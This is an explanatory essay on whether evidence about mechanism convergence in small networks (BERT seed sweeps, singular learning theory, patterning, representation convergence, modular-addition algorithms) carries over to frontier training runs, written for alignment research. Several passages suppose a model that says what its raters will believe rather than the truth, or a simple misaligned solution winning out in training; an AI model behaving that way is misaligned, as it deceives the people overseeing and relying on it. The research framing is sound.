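# Whether small-model evidence on mechanism convergence transfers to frontier training runs

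## The question and the background it needs

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, which start as random numbers, until its outputs fit a set of training examples. Often more than one rule fits, so two networks can agree on every training example but follow different rules and give different outputs only on inputs unlike those examples. Researchers have studied this mostly in small networks, which they can train hundreds of times. Developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, once on trillions of words of mixed text, and then put it through several further stages. It is unsettled how far the findings from small networks apply to frontier models. The answer matters for AI safety because developers try to instil good behaviour largely by choosing what a model learns from.

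Two networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another could use different methods. One could output yes whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, while the other could use who did what to whom. Given "The doctor visited the lawyer on Monday" and then "The doctor visited the lawyer", both output yes. If every training pair is like that one, the two networks give the same outputs on all the training data. If the second sentence is instead "The lawyer visited the doctor", the word-matching network still outputs yes, but the other outputs no.

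Something close to this happened with BERT, an early language model from Google. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained it 100 times on a large collection of such sentence pairs. Every run began from the same copy of BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the examples. On new pairs of the same kind, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. This wide spread was concentrated in sentences where word overlap points to the wrong answer, and most of the harder test categories did not show it.

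A gap in scores alone does not prove that the runs compute their answers differently. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better runs as using syntax and the failing ones as treating a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. It also cites Juneja and colleagues' finding that the two groups sit in separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them. That makes noise an unlikely explanation for the gap.

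Such an internal rule is called a mechanism. It is the computation by which a trained network produces a behaviour, as distinct from the behaviour itself. A circuit is the set of network parts that together carry out one mechanism. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, those parts include attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and usually the order of its data. A seed sweep repeats the same training with only the seed changed. Ordinary test questions come from the same source as the training data, so they could not separate the BERT runs. Separating them required an out-of-distribution test, whose inputs are unlike the training data.

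Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, connect this to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. They argue that most alignment methods work by shaping the data a model learns from, and so affect the mechanism only indirectly. If several mechanisms fit the data, a model can learn the wrong one and still pass every familiar test. They acknowledge a rival view that understanding internal structure may be unnecessary for alignment, or may be out of reach.

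### Agreement between runs and control through data

Discussions of this evidence often conflate mechanism convergence with controllability. Mechanism convergence means that independent training runs arrive at the same mechanism. Controllability is the degree to which a chosen change to the data or the schedule reliably changes which mechanism forms. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a trained model by its architecture, its initial weights and its dataset. In these terms, a test of convergence varies the initial weights and keeps the data fixed, while a test of controllability makes a data intervention, which means adding, removing, reweighting or reordering training data.

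Let p(m | D) be the share of seeds that end up with mechanism m after training on data D. Runs converge on D if p(m | D) is close to 1 for a single m. Altering the dataset to D′ gives control to the extent that p(m | D′) differs from p(m | D). The spread within one distribution does not determine how much it differs from another, so there can be both convergence and control, either one alone, or neither. The cases below are invented.

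| | Changing the data changes the mechanism | Changing the data leaves the mechanism alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeds agree** | Every run matches words. After the developer adds swapped sentences, every run uses grammar. | Every run builds the same copying circuit, whether it trains on novels, news or code. |
| **Seeds disagree** | Half the runs match words. After the developer adds swapped sentences, one in twenty does. | Half the runs match words, and half still do after every addition the developer tries. |

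In the top left cell, all the seeds agree, but they all change together when the data change. Agreement across seeds is therefore no evidence that the outcome is fixed, because the data may have determined it. A developer can still have control when seeds disagree, though the disagreement weakens that control for anyone who trains only once. In the bottom left cell, the developer has shifted the odds substantially but still has a 5% chance of getting the word-matching model.

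Successful interventions are also stronger evidence than failed ones. One intervention that works across many seeds establishes control over that mechanism, while repeated failures show only that those particular interventions did not work.

### Path dependence

Alignment researchers have debated much of this question under the heading of path dependence, the sensitivity of the final model to the details and order of its training. If path dependence is high, circuits that form early persist and shape what forms after them. A check halfway through training would then be a good guide to the finished model, and an early correction would tend to stick. If researchers could confirm that a model answers honestly while it was still simple enough to inspect, they would have some reason to expect it to stay honest as it grew more capable. But two laboratories following roughly the same recipe might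 get models that generalise differently, so a safe recipe would have to be copied exactly. Predicting the result would also require following the order in which the network learns things, because a fixed preference, such as one for simple solutions, would not determine it.

If path dependence is low, late training can replace early circuits, and runs produce similar final models regardless of what happened earlier. Checks made midway through training are then no longer useful, and early corrections don't last. But small differences between laboratories matter less, and theorists can reason about which final model training favours without tracing how it develops.

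The single label covers two questions, though. One is how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and the other is how well one run predicts another. If every run passes through the same sequence of circuits and keeps them all, both predictions succeed, although people tend to assume that when one is good the other is poor.

Low path dependence also leaves room for control, because the content of the data can still matter even when its order matters little. A training process could be entirely unaffected by the seed and the ordering and still respond to every change in the dataset's content.

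When runs differ, they may spread along a continuum or be bimodal, falling into two separate clusters. If each cluster is stable, the effect of a weak intervention fades as training continues, while a stronger one moves the run permanently into the other cluster. An average over seeds would hide the clusters, since a mean accuracy of 50% can come from runs that all score about 50% or from an even mix of runs that score 100% and 0%.

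It is probably a mistake to ask whether deep learning as a whole is path dependent, because the BERT result concerns one fine-tuning procedure on one task, and other procedures may behave quite differently. Low path dependence is also harder to demonstrate than high path dependence. It requires runs to agree on nearly every input anyone might try, since a single test on which they diverge is enough to show that training details matter.

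### What counts as the same mechanism

Two training runs almost never end with the same weights, so anyone who claims that they converged needs to specify the level of description at which they match. Trott proposes five axes along which a finding about one model might hold for another.

The functional axis is the least demanding. Models match on it if each has some part that does the job, wherever that part sits. They match on the developmental axis if the part appears at a similar point in training, for instance after 2 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They match on the positional axis if the part is at a similar place in the network, such as halfway up the layers, and on the relational axis if it connects to other parts in the same way, for example by sitting one layer after the heads that feed it. They match on the configurational axis if the part occupies the same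 region of the space of possible weights.

Some differences on these axes do not matter. For example, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so we have no reason to expect the first head of layer three to do the same thing in two runs. Matching heads by number would make the runs look different even if they had learned the same mechanisms.

Induction heads do well by this standard. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once in a text, the head helps the model predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" comes up. According to Trott, induction heads in different models perform the same function, emerge along similar trajectories, rely on a partner head that attends to the previous token, and tend to sit at similar relative depths. Trott also measured a simpler kind of head in repeated runs of small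 models, and found that the runs were more similar in when the head emerged than in where.

Trott also suggests why induction heads form so consistently across training runs. Their function is defined over tokens, the units the model works with, and it directly serves the training objective of predicting the next token. Honesty is a human concept that is much further from that objective. Consistent induction heads are therefore weak evidence that different runs would also develop the same mechanism for honesty.

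The functional axis matters most for alignment, provided that function is also tested on inputs outside the training distribution. All 100 BERT runs appeared to have the same function when compared only by their scores on questions like those in training.

### How developers make a frontier model

Public accounts of frontier training give little of the detail most needed to answer this question. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 entries for open-weight and open-source models on what their developers disclosed about pretraining. All 41 met its standard for describing the training stages and 37 met it for the amount of data, but only three did so for the mix of subject domains and two for the mix of languages. Researchers therefore have to use a fully documented open model as a substitute for models without that documentation.

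*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provides one and covers six models. The largest has 375 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Its training began with pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material. The team changed the data mixture partway through.

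Midtraining, the last part of base-model training, came next and used a smaller, higher-quality dataset. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. K2-Horizon's midtraining used about 1.9 trillion tokens in four stages. The prediction task stayed the same, but the data included more long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following, along with records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

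Post-training is everything after that. The K2 Team made five copies of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain. They trained each copy by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcomes, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model and finished with about 330 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses. The order varies between developers. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, and then reinforcement learning.

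Pretraining takes most of the computing power, so the K2 Team used small experiments to settle its main choices beforehand. Developers already trust some results to transfer from small models to large ones, and there is evidence to support this. Four of the K2-Horizon models, spanning nearly a tenfold range of size, followed almost the same normalised loss curve. In November 2026 Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reported that a trend fitted to four small models had predicted a fifth model's benchmark average to within 0.3 points. But these results concern loss and benchmark scores, and the BERT runs matched on scores while differing in mechanism.

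Besides size, three features distinguish frontier training from the typical small experiment. The first is that pretraining happens once. The six K2-Horizon models differ in size or design, and none repeats another with a new seed. The obvious reason is the compute required. The main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took roughly 40,000 GPU-days, while the smallest Olmicro model needs about eight, on newer chips, so a seed sweep that is routine for the small model is infeasible for the large one. Later stages are sometimes repeated. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, merged two midtraining runs and tried four learning rates for fine-tuning. But such trials are designed to pick the best-scoring model, not to reveal whether the candidates work by different rules.

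Frontier runs also differ from small-model experiments in their data. A toy dataset can fit two rules equally well, as when every training string of brackets satisfies both a rule that counts brackets and a rule that checks their nesting. K2-Horizon's 15 trillion tokens of mixed pretraining text probably include passages that distinguish most such pairs of rules, which should favour convergence. The size of the dataset also dilutes interventions, since a billion added tokens would make up only about one part in 15,000. Some pairs of rules may remain indistinguishable with any amount of text. For example, a model that tells the truth and a model that says what its raters will believe give the same answers wherever the raters know the truth.

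Frontier models are also trained in several stages. Most toy experiments end when the network has learned its one task, whereas a frontier model goes on to new data and new objectives, which might preserve a mechanism from pretraining, replace it, or leave it in place but unused. The later stages use far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the 5.93 trillion in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so a run that happens to succeed early with one approach will produce more attempts of that kind to learn from. A chance difference between runs could therefore grow.

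## Theory of which mechanism training selects

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives the most explicit account of which mechanism to expect when several fit the training data. The theory describes Bayesian inference, which starts with probability spread over all possible weight settings and shifts it, as data arrive, towards the settings that predict the data well. A mechanism is favoured if much of the resulting distribution, called the posterior, lies around weights that carry it out. The theory's central formula trades a solution's accuracy against its complexity. However, developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts one set of weights step by step, rather than by Bayesian inference.

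### Free energy and complexity

For a solution with average loss L after n training samples, the formula is roughly

free energy = nL + λ log n

where log is the natural logarithm. The solution with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Loss is in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. The remaining symbol, λ, is the local learning coefficient, which measures complexity by the shape of the loss around the solution. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within some small tolerance of the minimum. Halving the tolerance shrinks the volume of that set by a factor of about 2^λ, so with a λ of 3 it shrinks eightfold. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the coefficient as the number of bits needed to specify weights half again closer to the best ones.

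In a textbook statistical model, λ is half the number of weights. It is usually lower in a neural network because a change in one weight can offset a change in another. Suppose a model has two weights, only their product affects the output, and the right product is 6. Then 2 × 3 works as well as 1 × 6, and so does any other pair with that product. Here λ is ½, whereas it would be 1 if the two weights were independent.

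The λ log n term comes from this volume. After n samples, the posterior puts little probability on weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The volume of settings within 1/n of the minimum is proportional to n^−λ, and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n. Two solutions with equal loss can therefore differ greatly in how many nearby settings implement them. The simpler one has more, and its advantage grows with the data because the complex solution loses volume faster as 1/n shrinks. If loss is equal, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are about n raised to the difference in their λ values. With 100,000 samples, a difference of 1 gives odds of about 100,000 to 1.

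### When small differences in loss decide the outcome

Suppose solution A's loss is δ nats per sample lower than solution B's, but its coefficient is 100 higher. Over n samples, A's total loss is lower by nδ and its complexity term is higher by 100 log n, so A is favored once δ exceeds 100 log n / n.

| Samples (n) | Extra complexity cost, 100 log n | Loss advantage A needs per sample |
|---|---|---|
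| 100,000 | 1,151 nats | 0.0115 nats |
| 1 billion | 2,072 nats | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ nats |
| 10 trillion | 2,993 nats | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats |

The complexity penalty less than triples down the table, while the amount of data grows a hundred-million-fold. Suppose A's only advantage is that its loss is one nat lower on each of certain rare examples. With 100,000 samples, A needs about 1,150 of these examples to offset the penalty, or more than one in a hundred. With ten trillion samples, it needs about 3,000, or one in three billion.

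So with a data mixture the size of a frontier pretraining set, tiny differences in loss should usually determine which mechanism training selects. The gap of 100 is invented, and mechanisms in a very large model might differ by far more, but even a gap of a million would only raise the last threshold to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

But if two rules differ only on inputs absent from the data, δ is zero at every n. More data of the same kind will never favour the more complex rule, and the formula will favour the simpler one by a growing margin.

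Toy tasks with ambiguous data, such as the bracket task, are built to have ties of this kind. Web-scale training data full of computer code probably breaks the tie in the bracket task, since a few thousand strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order might be enough. So when runs with different seeds learn different rules on such a task, that is weak evidence that frontier runs would also differ on those two rules. It is more relevant to rules that may stay tied in frontier data too, such as telling the truth and saying what raters will believe.

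When two solutions differ only slightly in loss, the amount of data can determine which one the formula favors. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the formula to argue that a simple but misaligned solution can beat the intended one even when the intended one has the lowest loss. The simple solution stays ahead as long as n / log n is below the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. With a λ gap of 100 and a loss gap of one millionth of a nat, it stays ahead until about 2 billion samples. A pretraining run would pass that point early, but many fine-tuning runs would never reach it. If the formula applies to fine-tuning at all, small experiments may be a better guide to the later stages of training than to pretraining.

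### Does gradient descent follow the formula?

All of this assumes that gradient descent tends to end up where the posterior is concentrated. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested this theory in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using transformers with 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence listed inputs and outputs linked by a hidden linear rule from a fixed set of M rules, and the model had to predict the next output. A model could learn ridge regression, a general method that estimates any linear rule from examples, or it could memorise the M rules and identify which one was in use. Memorising gives lower loss on the training distribution, but the memorised solution becomes more complex as M grows.

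When M was between 16 and 128, models first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorised solution. The formula suggests this order, since it favours the simple solution early in training and the accurate one later. The estimated λ of the memorising models also rose with M, passing that of ridge regression at about the value of M where this two-stage pattern first appeared. But when M was 362 or more, the models never left ridge regression, although the formula implies that they eventually should. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference as possible reasons, and leave the question open.

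Their test also treats more training steps as if they were more samples. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They study grokking, in which a network memorises a small dataset and only much later, often abruptly, starts to generalise. The dataset never grows, so n is constant. They use λ to rank the memorising and generalising solutions, and treat the timing of the switch as a matter of optimisation dynamics. In their small networks, the estimated λ tracked the onset of generalisation. But when the two solutions have nearly equal loss, the main terms of the formula favour the generalising one from the start, so they do not explain why the network spends so long memorising.

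Theoretical work on gradient descent suggests that the match may be only local. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They derive a steady state that resembles the posterior, adjusted for which regions the process can reach. The adjustment matters because a mechanism could have most of the posterior probability and still be unreachable from a given starting point. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) goes further and finds little reason in advance to expect such methods to prefer the simple solutions that Bayesian inference favours.

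Gradient descent with suitable random noise samples from the posterior if it runs for long enough. But *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that training forever without noise need not give the same result as training forever with noise and then removing it. Without noise, a run can stay in the first basin it enters. Frontier runs have some noise, but their budget is fixed, and nothing guarantees that they get near the steady state.

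Seed sweeps offer a rough check on whether gradient descent samples the posterior. If it did, and one solution were clearly simpler, nearly every seed should find that solution. But the BERT runs varied widely, and small transformers trained on the bracket task split between counting and nesting. At 100,000 samples, the formula gives odds of about 3 to 1 only if the gap in λ is as small as 0.1. Perhaps the rules are that close in complexity, or smaller terms in the formula offset a larger gap. It seems at least as likely that the starting weights decide which solution a run can reach, an effect the formula leaves out.

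The theory also assumes independent samples, but neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent. Suppose the ten trillion tokens come as ten billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and each document counts as one sample. There are then a thousand times fewer samples, but the total that Solution A must save falls only from 3,000 nats to about 2,300.

Training in stages is a more serious violation, because the data distribution changes between stages and, in reinforcement learning, depends on the model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of agents would need Bayesian statistics for samples that are not independent. Until someone works that out, applying the formula to a whole frontier training pipeline is speculative.

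Finally, the formula is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate as n grows without limit while the model stays the same size. It omits terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the effect of the initial spread of probability. These terms could be large even when n is ten trillion, because frontier models grow along with their data. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on only about 40 tokens per weight.

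Methods for measuring λ also lag behind frontier scale. Researchers estimate λ by sampling weights around a trained model and recording how much the loss rises on average. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), this method had been used on language models with up to 100 million weights, a few thousand times fewer than the largest K2-Horizon model has.

### Susceptibilities and the patterning equation

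Wang and Murfet use the same framework to calculate how a change in data should affect a network's structure, a method they call patterning. It starts from an observable, a quantity φ computed from the weights. For an attention head, φ measures how much the loss rises when that head's weights vary and every other weight stays at its trained value. The average of φ over the posterior, μ, describes how tightly the data constrain the head.

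Now replace a small fraction h of the training distribution with some probe data, such as extra copies of one kind of sentence. If a weight setting has loss L on the original data and ℓ on the probe data, its new loss is L + h(ℓ − L). The posterior gives each setting a weight proportional to exp(−n × loss), so probability moves towards settings that do relatively well on the probe. Differentiating the average of φ with respect to h, at h = 0, gives

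dμ/dh = −n Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance over the posterior. Dividing by n leaves the susceptibility, χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L). A head has a high susceptibility to a sentence if the changes to that head that hurt the model overall tend to help, or hurt less, on that sentence. No retraining is needed to estimate χ, because the covariance comes from sampling weights around the model that already exists.

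With many observables and many kinds of data, the susceptibilities form a matrix. It has one row for each observable and one column for each kind of data. Absorbing the constant factor, a small change in the data mixture, dh, produces a structural change dμ = χ dh. Patterning runs this backwards:

dh = χ† dμ_target

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse, which extends matrix inversion to matrices that have no inverse. It gives the smallest reweighting that produces the desired change, or comes as close to it as possible.

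Some targets can't be reached by changing the data mixture. For example, suppose two attention heads each have a susceptibility of 2 to one kind of text and 1 to another. To raise both observables by 1, the equation's solution is to add 0.4 units of the first kind and 0.2 of the second. But no mixture can raise one observable and lower the other, because the heads respond identically to both kinds of text. In linear algebra, such a target lies in the left null space of χ. To reach it, a developer would need new kinds of data or a change to something other than the data.

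Targets that are barely possible can be nearly as hard to reach. If the second head's susceptibility to the second kind of text is 1.01, moving the heads by 1 each in opposite directions requires adding about 100 units of the first kind of text and removing 200 of the second. That reweighting is far too large for the equation to be reliable.

The equation is linear because χ is a slope measured at the current data distribution, and that slope can change as the data changes. The measurement is also local in the weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) explains that the sampling includes a penalty that keeps the weights close to those of the trained model. χ can therefore describe how one solution responds, but a large enough change in data may move most of the posterior to a different solution, and a slope measured around the old one would not predict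 that shift.

One of Wang and Murfet's predictions failed in the bracket task. They added strings chosen to raise the λ of the counting rule, but λ fell for both rules. It fell more for nesting, which still shifted the balance towards nesting as they had intended. They suggest the change may have been too large for a linear approximation.

Wang and Murfet added only strings that both rules classify identically, so the rules' complexity changed while their losses stayed equal. In principle, then, developers could influence which of two mechanisms training selects even with no examples on which the mechanisms disagree. The demonstrations used small models (the largest language model had 3 million weights), and Wang and Murfet say that larger models will need estimates of χ that take less compute.

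### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A separate argument predicts that convergence should increase with scale. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The claim is about representations, meaning the patterns of internal activity that inputs produce, and about which inputs a network treats as similar.

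Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. A network that must do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size. The argument from many tasks resembles the worked example above, in which a broad mixture leaves few ties, but it doesn't settle which rule networks learn when every task leaves the rules tied. Only the preference for simplicity could then make networks agree, and the simplest rule may not be the one developers want.

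Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, then measured the overlap. The overlap was greater for better language models, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

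In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, one of several challenges published in 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that wider and deeper networks can score higher on similarity by chance. Wide representations can look alike even when unrelated, and deep networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. After they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled pairings, the upward trend in global measures of similarity largely disappeared. Representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but no longer in how far apart the items were.

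Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the neighbour results. With only 1,024 items, an item may have the same nearest neighbour in two models because the pool contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the pool to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend on reasoning benchmarks.

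The dispute about global convergence is not settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend when applied to the best-matching pair of layers. With fixed layers, the trend among language models kept its sign. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures also compare different things, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

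Most of this argument is about comparing images with text, but the question for frontier training is whether two runs on the same text would agree. The critics' own results on that narrower question are encouraging. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models given the same kind of input kept much of their agreement in the larger pools, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62. Six language models from different families also ordered captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

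But networks with similar representations can still use different mechanisms. Two networks could represent a string of brackets almost identically, including how many are open at each point, and apply different rules to that information. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights had similar representations mainly in the layers that process the input, and that this similarity did not extend to the computation that turns the input into a decision. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Networks with random weights scored higher on similarity than trained ones, which suggests that much of the measured similarity comes from shared architecture.

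Representations are still some evidence about mechanisms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound on how far two models' mechanisms can differ when their representations are similar. The bound is useful only when the representations preserve enough detail about the circuits. Checking this for a frontier model would require already knowing a good deal about its circuits.

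## Independent runs on toy arithmetic

Modular addition is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock face, so with a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 is 2. Researchers have reverse-engineered small networks on this task more thoroughly than on any other, so it is a good test of whether independent runs reach their answers in the same way. Experiments often use a modulus of 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c. The highest-scoring c is its answer. Well-trained networks get all 3,481 questions right, so any difference between them is internal.

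### The clock and the pizza

The two best-known algorithms for the task both start by placing the numbers around a circle. The number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus. The frequency k is the whole number of times the positions go around the circle as a increases from 0 to p. With p = 12 and k = 1, the circle is a clock face with 30° between neighbours. With p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, because k and 59 − k give mirror-image arrangements.

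Neel Nanda and colleagues described the clock algorithm in 2023, after taking apart a small transformer. It adds the two angles by multiplying their sines and cosines:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

A similar identity gives the sine. The score for each answer is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. For 8 + 6, the angles 240° and 180° add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

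In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a different algorithm in a similar transformer whose attention gave every token the same fixed weight. The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at 210°, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 2 lie on the line through the centre from 30° to 210°, so the line identifies the answer.

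To read off the answer, the network has to treat both ends of the line alike. Doubling the angle does this, since 30° and 210° both become 60°. The network can double an angle using only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy to build from standard neurons. The final score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor is zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, the pairs (10, 4) and (11, 5) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their answers are 2 and 4. Unlike a clock, a pizza with one circle cannot tell these pairs apart.

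Networks compensate for this by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. A clock network scored 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b even with one circle.

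Which algorithm forms depends mainly on the network's design. The clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply. Zhong and colleagues kept the training task the same and varied how far attention could depart from fixed weights. As they allowed more departure, the learned algorithm switched sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed more departure before the switch, which the researchers attribute to width strengthening the linear layers more than the attention. The starting weights could also affect which algorithm a run learned.

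The clock and pizza categories are less distinct than their names suggest. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers of the pizza design with different seeds and studied one closely. Its output scores fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 against 0.86, because of a weaker second signal, at twice the main frequency, that helps most where the pizza method is least reliable. The pizza formula fitted better in the part of the computation that uses absolute values, at 0.99 against 0.85, so classifying this network by its outputs alone would have put it in the wrong category.

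### Why runs differ in frequency

Most of Yip and colleagues' runs relied on three to five main frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the 29 available. There are 23,751 ways to choose four frequencies from 29, so two runs will almost never use the same set.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the frequency each neuron learns to its starting weights. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. The frequency that starts out largest and has the best-aligned input and output weights grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. He, Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified two-layer network.

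Even if chance determines which frequency each neuron learns, separate runs can still use the same set of frequencies. The main example from He and colleagues had 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, which allows only 11 frequencies, and all 11 appeared. Two runs like that would differ in which neurons carry which frequencies, but both would use all 11.

### The Chinese Remainder unification

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, the remainders on division by 3 and by 4 determine any number from 0 to 11. To compute 8 + 6 modulo 12, first find that both remainders are 2. The numbers in that range with remainder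 2 on division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those with remainder 2 on division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10, so the answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

A prime such as 59 cannot be split like this, so McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version in which a neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its frequency's circle. Each frequency orders the numbers differently around the circle, so the groups differ, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. They calculate that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. They are unsure which constants are realistic, but with one choice the number is the natural logarithm of the modulus, about 4.1 for 59, which is within Yip and colleagues' range of three to five.

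The experiments used networks with one to four layers and ten seeds for each combination of training settings. Replacing the neurons with fitted sine waves left accuracy intact across a wide range of settings. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks more often learned frequencies that split the problem exactly.

The unification keeps the sine waves, the use of several frequencies to narrow down the answer, and the logarithmic growth, but leaves out which frequencies a network uses and whether it multiplies or averages its inputs. Their theorem about groups of answers adds little by itself, since they acknowledge that any neuron computing a sine wave satisfies it. The evidence for the unification is therefore mostly the experimental finding that neurons do compute sine waves.

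In a follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock does not occur naturally. They examined the network that Zhong and colleagues had released as their example of a clock, and found that the inputs to its first layer of neurons formed a filled disc, the shape that averaging produces. They also trained 703 networks of each design, and those with ordinary attention looked nearly the same on their measures as those with fixed attention.

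This probably overstates the similarity. Zhong and colleagues' older measures still partly separate the two designs, and some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention carry a multiplied term. When Zhong and colleagues cut the released clock down to one circle, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. Its first layer has the same geometry as a pizza's, but it fails differently under the same intervention. The difference between clock and pizza may be one of degree, but it affects what the network does.

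### Algorithmic Core Extraction

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, introduces a way to compare runs without first guessing the algorithm. Algorithmic Core Extraction looks for a small subspace of a layer's activity, the core, that is both necessary and sufficient for a task. It has three steps:

1. **Extract.** Record the layer's activations on many inputs in a matrix H, and the sensitivity of the outputs to those activations in a matrix J. A singular value decomposition of HJᵀ ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them and how strongly the outputs respond. The top few directions span the core.
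2. **Validate.** Keep only the core and check that performance survives, then remove only the core and check that performance falls to chance.
3. **Identify.** Fit a matrix that maps the core's state at one step to its state at the next. Its eigenvalues describe the dynamics in a way that does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers on a four-state Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. At each step, the chain stayed in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moved to the next one. Each network had a three-dimensional core inside a 64-dimensional layer. The core alone gave 74.8% accuracy, the same as the full network. Without the core, accuracy fell to about 25%, which is chance.

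The cores lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces, with overlaps of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But after a linear change of coordinates, they matched closely. Schiffman puts the correlations near 0.99, though the published values average about 0.98. The fitted eigenvalues also matched those of the chain.

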